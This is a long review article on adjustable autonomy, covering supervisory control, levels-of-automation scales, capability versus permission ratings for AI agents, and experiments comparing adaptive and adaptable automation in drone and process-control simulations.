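# Adjustable autonomy and policy-governed delegation: machines whose independence people can change while they run

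## Tools, teammates and the idea of adjustable autonomy

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, while a system runs, what it may, must or can do without a person. A pilot who hands control to the autopilot for the cruise and takes it back for the landing uses a simple form of it. Researchers in defence, space robotics and human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together) developed the idea because machines could do more by themselves, but not everything. They wanted something between a machine that only carries out instructions and one that people treat as a partner. The term dates from the late 1990s, though people were overseeing machines that did most of the work before then.

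### Supervisory control

Engineers call that practice supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while automation does the continuous work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, traces the term to an analogy with human staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. How closely the manager has to follow the work depends on how capable the staff are. In supervisory control, a computer takes the staff's place. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes the control loop, sensing the effects of its own actions and responding to them with only a blanket authorization from the supervisor.

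The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. These steps repeat at different speeds. Small adjustments happen constantly during monitoring, interventions that lead to new instructions come less often, and lessons that change the plan take longest. The simplest case in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In a nuclear power plant, electronics insert boron rods and inject coolant when something goes badly wrong, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures.

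SUPERMAN, a robot arm system that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were developing in the late 1970s, illustrates what "instructing" involved. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed it on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and then recorded a grip and a half turn. The next instruction told the arm to pull on the nut. If the force stayed above a set value, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, let go and turned again. If the force was lower, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or stop everything with a button.

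### Ten levels and four functions

Remote work under water also produced the best-known scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a fully autonomous robot for such jobs, so the two described degrees of automation that would bring some of the benefit without a complete solution. They also meant, according to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not. Their scale has ten levels. Four of them, in the shortened wording that most later authors reprint, give the range:

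- Level 1: the computer offers no assistance, and the person takes all decisions and actions.
- Level 5: the computer suggests one course of action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, and levels 7 to 9 in whether the person is told about an action afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 probably matters most for authority, because at level 6 the machine goes ahead if the person says nothing, whereas at level 5 it does not.

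Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the title of the scale's original table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole activities by teams of people and machines. The original table ran to three pages and set out the person's functions next to the computer's, with arrows between them, whereas the short list describes only the computer. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. He has also varied their number, and printed a version with nine in *Automation as alien* (2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers.

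A single level for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. In air traffic control, for example, software might follow the traffic and pick out a possible collision, so that acquisition and analysis are highly automated, while the controller still chooses the remedy and radios the aircraft. Such a system has four levels of automation, one for each function, and a designer can raise one without changing the others.

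*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, reports the criticism that scales of this kind lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. It also reports a reply from two human factors researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, that the scales give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous" and that the level can change during the work. The critics still have a point, because the 1978 list doesn't specify who would change the level, or when.

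### What people mean by a tool and by a teammate

People who call a machine a tool mean that a person decides what it is for, directs its use and answers for the result. The machine may be very sophisticated, and some who prefer the word want a great deal of automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, for example, argues that high automation and high human control can go together. People who prefer "tool" fear that calling machines teammates will lead people to give up understanding and responsibility to something that can have neither. Many of their worries appear in Sheridan's list, in *Automation*, of the ways automation alienates people: loss of skill, loss of control over one's work, mystification and misplaced trust, and the "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility". Sheridan thinks that some combination of people and automatic machines works better than either alone, usually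 with the person as supervisor, and he does not conclude that machines should do less.

People who call a machine a teammate usually mean that it helps others with their work as well as acting on its own. Johnson and colleagues, who expect software and robots to become "less like tools and more like teammates", have in mind the small things that members of a good team do for each other. A colleague mentions that she is running late, warns someone to watch the step, or notices that it has started to rain. She could finish her own part without doing any of this, but the work goes better because she does it. The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player", such as letting others direct it and predict what it will do. People who hold this view worry that a tool, however capable, leaves the person with all the coordination. A tool may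 also follow its instructions to a bad end, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrated with the golem, a creature of Jewish legend that does what its makers order even when that is not what they want.

People who see machines as tools and people who see them as teammates disagree less about how much machines should do than those words suggest. Johnson and colleagues want to meet the challenges of teamwork by making machines better at supporting the people who depend on them, and they say explicitly that they are not asking for more independent machines. Someone who prefers tools could want most of the same features, including clear progress reports and an easy way to redirect the machine. The two sides still differ on whether the machine may take the initiative and whether people should speak of it as sharing responsibility for the outcome.

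### How adjustable autonomy got its name

Early supervisory control divided tasks between person and machine in advance. Johnson and colleagues call this its main shortcoming, because different situations call for different divisions of the work. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center faced this problem from about 1994, when they needed to vary how much their robots and control software did unaided. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues used the new term in the title of their 1998 paper, *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*. They expected a Mars mission's crew and ground staff to want to control rovers and life-support equipment, and receive reports from them, in more or less detail depending on the situation.

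In March 1999 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium at Stanford University on adjustable autonomy for agents, meaning programs or robots that act on someone's behalf. The meeting introduced the term to more people, and its subjects went well beyond space. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, described a system that Honeywell was developing to help operators control oil refineries during abnormal situations. Other contributors discussed software assistants, which people were reluctant to use, partly because they had limited trust in them and partly because they felt they were losing control. Others started from delegation between a client and a contractor, and asked how much freedom the client grants and whether the contractor may widen or narrow that freedom on its own initiative.

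The timing of the idea had to do with a dispute about ordinary computer software. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), an article in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, refers to a series of well-publicized debates over whether intelligent agents should take care of users' needs entirely or users should keep control and make the decisions through graphical interfaces. Most agent software of the period either ran with no way for the user to step in or stopped for human input at every step. With adjustable autonomy, the same program could work alone at one moment and ask for instructions at the next.

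Much the same idea also went by other names, including sliding autonomy, flexible autonomy and dynamic task allocation. Under all of them, the division of work is decided while the system runs, whereas earlier designers had decided it once and built it in.

### Two senses of autonomy

Researchers on human-robot interaction use the word "autonomy" very loosely. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* finds that some papers use it as a label for a whole class of machines, such as autonomous vehicles, while others tie it to mind, agency or free will.

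Self-sufficiency is autonomy as capability, or what a system can do without help. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a Roomba, a household robot that vacuums a room unaided. Self-directedness is autonomy as freedom, or what a system may do without outside control. For example, two phones of the same model with the same software are equally able to install updates, but one may have permission to install them overnight while the other has to ask first. The Mars rover that Johnson and colleagues mention had little of this freedom, because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

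A machine can be fully autonomous in one sense and not at all in the other. Johnson and colleagues consider a computer in the middle of the ten-level scale that finds the options, selects one and carries it out, but does each only at a person's request or with their approval. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task, but it has no self-directedness, so the label "semi-autonomous" is inaccurate in both senses.

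Capability also depends on how broadly the task is defined. In the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars run by the US defence research agency DARPA, some cars could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous on an empty road, while even a car that completed the whole course could not have gone to buy groceries. Almost any machine is autonomous if the task is small enough, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation.

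When people adjust a machine's autonomy at run time, they mostly adjust its self-directedness. A rover's ground team, for example, can let it do more of what it is already able to do, but can't make it cleverer by changing a setting. The idea appeals to people who worry about control because a person grants the permission and can withdraw it.

The person who holds the permission may still not know what the machine is doing with it. In 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. In Sheridan's account, which quotes the accident report, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed,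 and neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed. The report blamed expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, so the crash is not simple proof against adjustable systems. But the crew's own actions had changed what the automation was doing, and the crew were formally in charge throughout.

Such cases lead Sheridan to ask who is responsible. People who take over manually need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes much longer than designers expect, and it is often unclear afterwards who should answer for the result. He asks system developers for guidelines that allocate authority and responsibility explicitly. Adjustable autonomy could help with this, because each change of setting is a decision that someone could be responsible for. But it can also give authority to whoever writes the rules for changing the setting, or to the machine, if the machine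 may change it. This leaves open whether changing a system's independence while it runs keeps people in authority or moves the choice between tool and teammate elsewhere.

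## What changes when autonomy is adjusted

Whether changing a setting moves authority from a person to a machine depends on what the setting alters. In *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) analyzed this by sorting the actions of an actor, which can be a person, a robot or a program, into sets. They treated self-sufficiency as a descriptive dimension of autonomy and self-directedness as a prescriptive one.

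### The sets of actions

- Potential actions: every action, by any actor, that is under consideration at all.
- Possible actions: the potential actions that some actor could plausibly carry out in the present situation.
- Performable actions: the possible actions that a particular actor has the abilities and resources to carry out.
- Permitted actions: the actions that the rules in force allow that actor.
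- Available actions: the actions that are both possible and permitted.
- Achievable actions: the available actions that the actor can also perform.
- Obligated actions: the actions that the rules require of the actor.

In symbols, where ∩ means the actions that two sets have in common:

available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

An action that is available but not performable is a permission the actor cannot use. When the actor could perform an action but is not permitted to, it matters a great deal whether anything outside the actor enforces the rule. Bradshaw and colleagues also distinguish what an actor can achieve independently from what several can achieve jointly. For example, a robot and an astronaut may be able to move a heavy rack together though neither could do it alone.

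An actor has absolute freedom when every possible action is permitted and none is obligatory. It has absolute capability when it can perform every possible action. Absolute autonomy requires both. These are theoretical extremes, and no real machine or person reaches absolute autonomy. A toy robot loose in an empty house has almost absolute freedom but hardly any capability.

### Four adjustments

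With these sets, an adjuster can change four things: permissions, obligations, possibilities and capabilities. Suppose a robot on a space station has ten possible actions. It can perform seven of them, and the rules permit four of those: reporting air readings, photographing experiments, inspecting the storage module and relaying video calls. The other three, moving supply bags, silencing alarms and taking inventory, are not permitted. The rules also permit the robot to replace an air filter, which it can't do. It is neither able nor permitted to repair a pump or draw blood. So five actions are available, and four of those are achievable. The robot must report air readings but can choose whether to do the other three achievable actions. Each row of the table makes one change to this starting case.

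| Change | Possible | Performable | Available | Achievable | Achievable and optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Permit taking inventory | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Forbid video calls | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Require photographs | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Stop requiring air readings | 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Close the storage module | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Dock a cargo ship that the robot could unload, without permitting it to | 11 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
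| Fit a tool for changing filters | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Disconnect the video link | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Bradshaw and colleagues use the inventory case to illustrate a wider permission. It suits a job where asking each time would trouble the crew more than an occasional mistake would, since someone can always count again. Narrower permissions make sense when the crew doubts the robot's competence or the stakes have risen. Granting a permission does not always let the robot achieve more. If the crew allowed it to repair the pump, the available set would grow to six, but the achievable set would stay at four. Bradshaw and colleagues advise keeping permissions within what the agent is likely to be able to achieve, and in this example the permission to change filters already exceeds that limit.

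Obligations change how much of the achievable set is optional for the robot, but not the set itself. Requiring photographs reduces the optional actions from three to two. A supervisor might add an obligation because a task is too important to leave to the robot's discretion, and might waive one when the robot lacks the time or battery power for all its duties. An obligation takes time and power to fulfill, so it can reduce autonomy without forbidding anything.

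People adjust possibilities by changing the situation. When the crew closes the storage module, nobody can inspect it, whatever the rules allow. Opening it again or docking a ship makes new actions possible, but the robot still needs the crew's permission to help unload the ship. Adding a tool, repairing a part or installing better software increases capabilities. An engineer may also reduce them, for example to save power or to make an accident impossible.

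Three of the changes in the table (forbidding video calls, closing the module and disconnecting the link) leave the robot with three achievable actions. For anyone worried about authority, that number matters less than how people undo each change and what happens if something goes wrong. A supervisor can lift a ban at once, whereas a broken link needs a repair. A robot that ignores the ban can still make a call, which is impossible without a link.

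### The case against a single ladder

A single autonomy rating for the whole robot would lose most of this detail. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the robot that reports air readings unprompted belongs near the top for that task but has no authority for the inventory, so an average would not describe its autonomy in either task.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes the objection in general terms. According to a list on a University of Colorado page, the first two myths are that autonomy is "unidimensional" and that there are "clearly separated 'levels of autonomy'". Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the first myth confuses self-sufficiency with self-directedness, which the sets above keep apart. Johnson and colleagues extend the objection to adjustable autonomy, which they count among the approaches that depend on the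 idea of levels. Their criticism fits systems in which a person can only raise or lower a single level of autonomy, but it fits the 2004 account less well, because there an adjuster can change one permission for one action.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) prompted the article on the seven myths. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, but it still recommended that they abandon levels. It had reviewed many studies of levels that the Department of Defense had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

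Like Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the task force points out that people may keep control of one function while delegating another that runs at the same time. A system can therefore be "in more than one discrete level simultaneously", and the division of work also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing. The task force also criticises how people use the scale. According to the task force, Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the services had turned them into development plans in which each higher level was the next thing to build. Engineers then concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that would show operators what it was doing. In the task force's view, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate.

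The first step is hard to dispute, because it follows from how missions work. The claim about brittle designs is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect, because it depends on the task force members' reading of earlier studies, on briefings and on examples from the field. The task force proposed that designers instead examine each system by the people it serves, from vehicle operator to mission commander; by phase of the mission; and by its trade-offs, such as excellent performance in expected conditions against the ability to cope with surprises. This is much more informative than a number, but also much more work.

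### Five roles for the user

Scales of autonomy have nevertheless come back with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and to act through tools such as a web browser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and names its five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, the paper describes an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and working environment at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

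- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
- Level 2, collaborator: the two divide up a plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over.
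- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval.
- Level 5, observer: the agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off.

This scale does not confuse capability with freedom, because capability stays constant while the level changes. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Giving an agent more tools increases its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The scale also covers the user's set of possible actions, which shrinks between levels 2 and 3, and again between 4 and 5, as the user loses ways to intervene.

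An agent's level on this scale does not specify which actions it may take. At level 4, the user can specify in advance what needs approval. If one user lists only login screens and another lists every purchase and file deletion, their level 4 agents will have very different achievable sets.

The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring an agent's level of autonomy measures its self-sufficiency instead. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round, and the level depends on how much help the agent needs to pass. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would therefore score below level 5, even though its design leaves the user nothing to do except watch. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents,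 also treats autonomy as a capability, defining it as the capacity to operate without external guidance.

Their proposal for "autonomy certificates" fits Bradshaw's sets better. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. The certificate would thus limit the agent's permissions and lapse when its capabilities or possibilities change.

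### Rating capability and permission separately

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), from a group at the oil company ExxonMobil, proposes rating what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent carries out a single task when a person calls it, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, must be reversible or must have some other safeguard. At A4 people set goals and limits without checking each step, and at A5 they set policies and delegate the decisions. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which fixes the highest permission available (C3 allows at most A3, for example). If necessary, they then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too great even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

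Zheng and colleagues describe two systems the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated its capability C4 because it can pursue a goal through several steps, but the company runs it at A3 because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3, but the company restricts it to A2 because its advice is hard to check independently and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. The company could also move the data system down to A2 and back up without rating its capability again.

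These cases show that people can apply the two scales to working systems, but not that the scheme reduces accidents. This is because Zheng and colleagues report no comparison with other ways of granting permission, and they are judging their own company's systems.

Judged against the sets, two numbers are clearly better than one, but each still covers a whole system. Letting the data system look up a log is presumably less risky than letting it start a repair job, yet both fall under A3. Zheng and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect some workflows in the field-report system to move up before others. Tying permission to general capability also causes a problem at the bottom of the scale. A thermostat has almost no capability, yet it switches the heating on throughout the day without asking, which is sensible because the task is so narrow. As a C1 system it could have no more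 than A1, and at A1 nothing acts until a person calls it. Feng and colleagues handle this case better, because they accept that a weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

### What a ladder is still good for

A level of autonomy is still useful for describing one function at one moment, which is how the Defense Science Board's task force understood Sheridan's original purpose. It can also tell users what to expect. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. A label such as "approver" would at least address the uncertainty about roles, provided the agent behaves accordingly.

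Organizations can also use levels as ceilings. Zheng and colleagues kept to five levels because lawyers, risk managers and engineers have to make consistent decisions about many systems, and few of them would work through a list of every action for each one. By setting a ceiling of A3, an organization can quickly rule out running a system unsupervised. Its operators still have to decide, action by action, what the system may do below that ceiling.

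Ladders of autonomy levels do the most harm when people use them as plans for the future, because the top level looks like the goal. The levels of driving automation defined by SAE, the automotive standards body, have had this effect on discussions of self-driving cars. According to an article in Technology and Society, people need ways to describe and compare new technologies, but a scheme that points in one direction, whether or not the destination is desirable, "makes for a poor roadmap". Feng and colleagues would probably agree about the top level of their own ladder, since they write that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

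## Who makes the change: the person, the machine or both

An organization that caps a system's autonomy still has to decide who adjusts it below that cap. Suppose an operator supervises several drones and checks the pictures they send back. At a medium setting, software proposes an answer for each picture and waits for the operator's consent. At a high setting, it enters the answer itself unless the operator vetoes it in time. As the mission gets busier or quieter, someone or something has to choose between the two settings.

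In adaptable automation, the operator chooses the level of automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes its own level, following a rule that its designers wrote. In a mixed-initiative system, either of them may make the change. A separate program can also make it by changing another agent's limits from outside. Static automation keeps the same level throughout. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) count an ordinary autopilot as static because, although the pilot can switch it on and off, its share of the work stays the same while it is on.

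Not everyone uses the words this way. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, treat "adjustable autonomy" and "adaptive automation" as synonyms and include changes that the user orders. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, applies "adaptive" to Playbook, an interface in which a person decides how much to hand over. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check who made the changes in each experiment instead of relying on the title.

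### What mixed initiative requires

Bradshaw and colleagues set three necessary conditions for mixed initiative. The parties must be engaged in a joint activity, in which what each does depends on what the other is doing. More than one of them must be able to take the initiative. Who takes it must remain open during the work rather than be fixed in advance. It is therefore not enough that both the person and the machine can change the machine's autonomy.

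A robot vacuum cleaner is a hard case for telling autonomy from mixed initiative. It is partly autonomous, since it finds its own way around the furniture, and both parties seem to take some initiative: the owner decides when to clean and the robot decides where to go next. But the owner usually presses the button and leaves the room. The robot can't suggest that the owner do the stairs while it does the hall, and the owner can't discuss the route with it. The division of work is set before cleaning starts and stays the same until the floor is clean. A machine can therefore have a good deal of autonomy without any mixed initiative.

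A program that does very little on its own could still share the initiative with its user if both were working on the same problem and either could propose the next step.

### What sets off an automatic change

An adaptive system needs a trigger, the condition that makes it change. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) separate triggers from the ways a system can modify its behavior. This is useful because the same trigger can lead to quite different changes. The National Academies committee lists five kinds of trigger.

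- Elapsed time: the system switches at set intervals, for example to give the operator regular periods of manual work.
- Critical events: the system switches when something specific happens in the outside world.
- Performance: the system switches when the operator's results fall below a threshold.
- Physiological measurements: the system estimates workload from the operator's body.
- Models: the system uses a model of human thinking to predict when the operator will need help.

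Designers can also combine them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US fighter aircraft uses an event trigger, taking over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the committee, people credit it with saving several lives, but it may also make pilots more complacent. A rule like this is easy for pilots to learn, but it doesn't consider how the pilot is coping, so in a less extreme case it could take over from someone who had the situation under control.

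Performance triggers do take account of that, but they react only after performance has begun to decline. Physiological triggers might react earlier. Vogl and colleagues mention heart recordings, brain recordings and eye tracking as ways to detect an overloaded pilot. But Farhadi and colleagues, who review robots that use body signals to infer what a person wants to do, describe these signals as noisy and as varying substantially between people and within one person.

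In some machines the change is gradual. Farhadi and colleagues give a common formula for blending a person's command with the machine's:

final command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The number α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. If a person uses a joystick to command a robot arm to move at 10 centimeters a second and the software computes a speed of 4, the arm moves at 7 when α is 0.5 and at 5.5 when α is 0.75. Designers can fix α, or let it rise as the arm nears an obstacle or as the software's estimate of what the person is reaching for becomes more certain. When α varies, control can pass gradually from the person to the machine, with no single moment of handover.

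### Competence, workload and unpredictability

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described the decision about who should choose as a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is how well the person and the machine together do the right thing in the circumstances they meet. Workload is the mental effort the person spends, including on directing the machine. Unpredictability is the person's uncertainty about what the automation will do and when. To reach a given level of competence, either the person has to put in effort or the automation has to make decisions the person can't fully foresee.

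If the drone operator chooses the setting, unpredictability falls because the software changes its behavior only when the operator tells it to. But workload rises, because the operator has to notice that a change would help, decide on it and make it. If the system chooses, the operator avoids that work but may find the software entering answers that it was only proposing a minute earlier. A designer can reduce both workload and unpredictability by accepting less competence, for instance by using simple software that does one easy job the same way every time. Better technology or a better interface can also ease the tradeoff among the three.

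Changing the setting saves the operator time only if enough pictures follow. In an invented example, each picture takes 10 seconds of attention at the medium setting and 4 at the high one, and noticing the need and changing the setting takes 30. For a burst of 20 pictures, the change saves 120 seconds, more than the 30 it takes. For a burst of four, it saves only 24, so the operator should leave the setting alone. An automatic change would save time in both cases, provided that the operator didn't need to check what the software was now doing.

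Raising the level of automation doesn't always reduce an operator's work, because operators often need to check the machine's suggestions. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes drone simulations for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, participants took longer on a routing task when automation was high because they spent time verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid.

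The work of choosing a level of automation also tends to come when people are busiest. The National Academies committee notes that operators may become too busy to change the level themselves, and Vogl and colleagues describe the choice as an extra task for pilots who are already overtaxed. But the committee reports that adaptable automation can produce more trust and better awareness of the situation, because people who make a change themselves can prepare for it.

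The trade-off is a way of thinking about designs rather than a measured law, since the three quantities have no common unit. Experiments on ordinary software support the part about predictability but also qualify it. In a laboratory comparison, users generally preferred menus they could customize to menus that rearranged themselves, and the self-arranging menus were no faster to use than the customizable or fixed ones. But *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) found that greater predictability and greater accuracy in an interface's automatic changes each made users much more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved users' performance and led them to use the adaptive part more. So people may put up with some surprise if the machine is usually right.

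### Degrees of sharing the choice

A designer can divide the choice of automation level between the person and the machine. Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority that a supervisor can delegate over a task. Choosing the level is itself a task, so the same degrees can apply to it. In the table's example, the drone operator is falling behind and a higher setting might help.

| Authority given to the software | How the setting changes |
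|---|---|
| None | The operator notices the problem and changes the setting |
| Monitor | The operator starts to make a change, and the software may criticize it |
| Recommend | The software suggests a higher setting, and the operator decides |
| Approval | The software proposes the change and makes it once the operator agrees |
| Override | The software makes the change, and the operator can reverse it |
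| Inform | The software makes the change and reports it, and the operator cannot reverse it |
| Full | The software makes the change and need not report it |

The top row is plain adaptable automation and the bottom row is purely adaptive automation. Miller argues that delegation reduces workload only if the supervisor hands over some authority. For the choice of level, this means that in the approval row the operator doesn't have to notice the problem but must still make a decision at a busy moment. In the override row the operator doesn't have to make the decision either, if they trust the software enough not to review each change. But Miller warns that a person may not be able to intervene in time and that intervening might make the system unstable.

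One experiment compared three ways of having people choose a machine's level of automation. Sixty participants trained for four hours on a simulated process control plant and then ran it for four hours, partly in noise. Some could choose the level freely, others received prompts, and others had to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of the noise, partly because the operators chose high levels of automation.

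### Adaptive against fixed automation

Ruff and Calhoun summarize a series of Air Force experiments in which participants were in charge of several simulated drones. Their tasks included assigning imaging jobs, re-routing the aircraft and analyzing the pictures. In the first adaptive experiment, an algorithm tracked each participant's performance on five types of task and raised or lowered the automation of the image analysis accordingly. In the comparison trials, the level of automation stayed the same. Participants did better on image analysis and other tasks with the adaptive version. They also preferred it and felt that it reduced their workload.

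The algorithm raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun's explanation is that performance tends to be better at a high level because the automation contributes to it, so the scores seldom met the threshold for returning work to the person. The scores were meant to show how the operator was coping, but they also reflected how well the software was doing. As a result, the algorithm tended to keep people at the levels where complacency is most likely. In an earlier experiment in the series, participants using a high level of automation missed a routing error that came after a run of reliable trials.

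The researchers then made the criteria for lowering the level of automation easier to meet than those for raising it. Participants spent more of their time at lower levels as a result, and they were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than with fixed automation. In both experiments the machine changed its own level, but the people who set its thresholds decided how much of the work the operator would usually keep.

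Another possible explanation for the improvement is that any change in the level of automation makes people more alert, whether or not it comes when they need it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, with 24 participants in two groups. The level followed performance for one group and changed with elapsed time for the other, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. The groups' performance did not differ significantly.

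That result weakens the claim that the timing of the changes matters, but it doesn't refute it. With only 24 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The level also changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the two groups differed in more than timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked design, in which each person in the control group receives the changes that a partner's performance produced. Both partners would then get the same changes at the same times, but the changes would match only one partner's needs.

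### Letting the person choose

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman used the same simulation in 2012 to compare adaptable and adaptive automation, with each participant working under both. In the adaptive trials the algorithm set the level of automation for the image analysis task, and in the adaptable trials the participant could change it at any time in a window on the screen. In the adaptable trials, participants were slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes but took slightly longer over the image analysis. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating the level may itself keep people alert, and that managing it takes effort. Both differences are in the direction that the trade-off predicts, but they are weak evidence for it because Ruff and Calhoun call them slight and give no effect sizes.

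Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the highest level, at which they needed to respond only to veto the software's recommendation (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). Less extraverted participants tended to pick a medium level, at which the software needed their consent (level 5). The operator's personality therefore influenced whether the machine went ahead when the person did nothing. An employer might not want that to vary from one shift to the next. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined another difference, how well people control their attention, in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, and they see understanding individual differences as a basis for better adaptable systems.

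Another experiment with the process control simulation compared event-based adaptive, performance-based adaptive and adaptable automation. Each of the 36 participants used one type, with three hours of training and four hours of testing in noise and in quiet. None of the three had a clear advantage in performance. Participants with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with performance-based automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

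This result doesn't fit the trade-off well, because the people who had to choose the level themselves should have felt the greater workload. One possible explanation is that a machine that reacts to your mistakes is stressful to work with, since each mistake may change what you have to do. Under the trade-off, that stress would count as an effect of unpredictability, but participants may well report it as workload on a questionnaire.

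The most recent of these experiments compared adaptable with fixed automation and had no adaptive condition. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) ran it online, first with 93 novices and then with 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only analyzed information, some had automation that also supported the decision, and some could switch between the two. The results were similar for novices and experts. People who could switch rarely did, but having the option could increase their sense of autonomy and led to high satisfaction without worsening performance or workload.

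The right to change the level of automation can matter even to people who rarely use it, as an employee may value being able to refuse an assignment without ever doing so. But if people hardly switch, adaptable automation is in practice fixed at whatever level they started with, and the designer who picks that level has most of the influence. The benefits in this experiment were also mainly in how people felt about their work, and feeling in control is different from stepping in when the automation is wrong.

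### Why the results differ

A review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies committee cites, found that the few studies comparing the two approaches generally favored adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference. Her conclusion and the mixed results above are both plausible, because the experiments differed in several ways that could affect the outcome.

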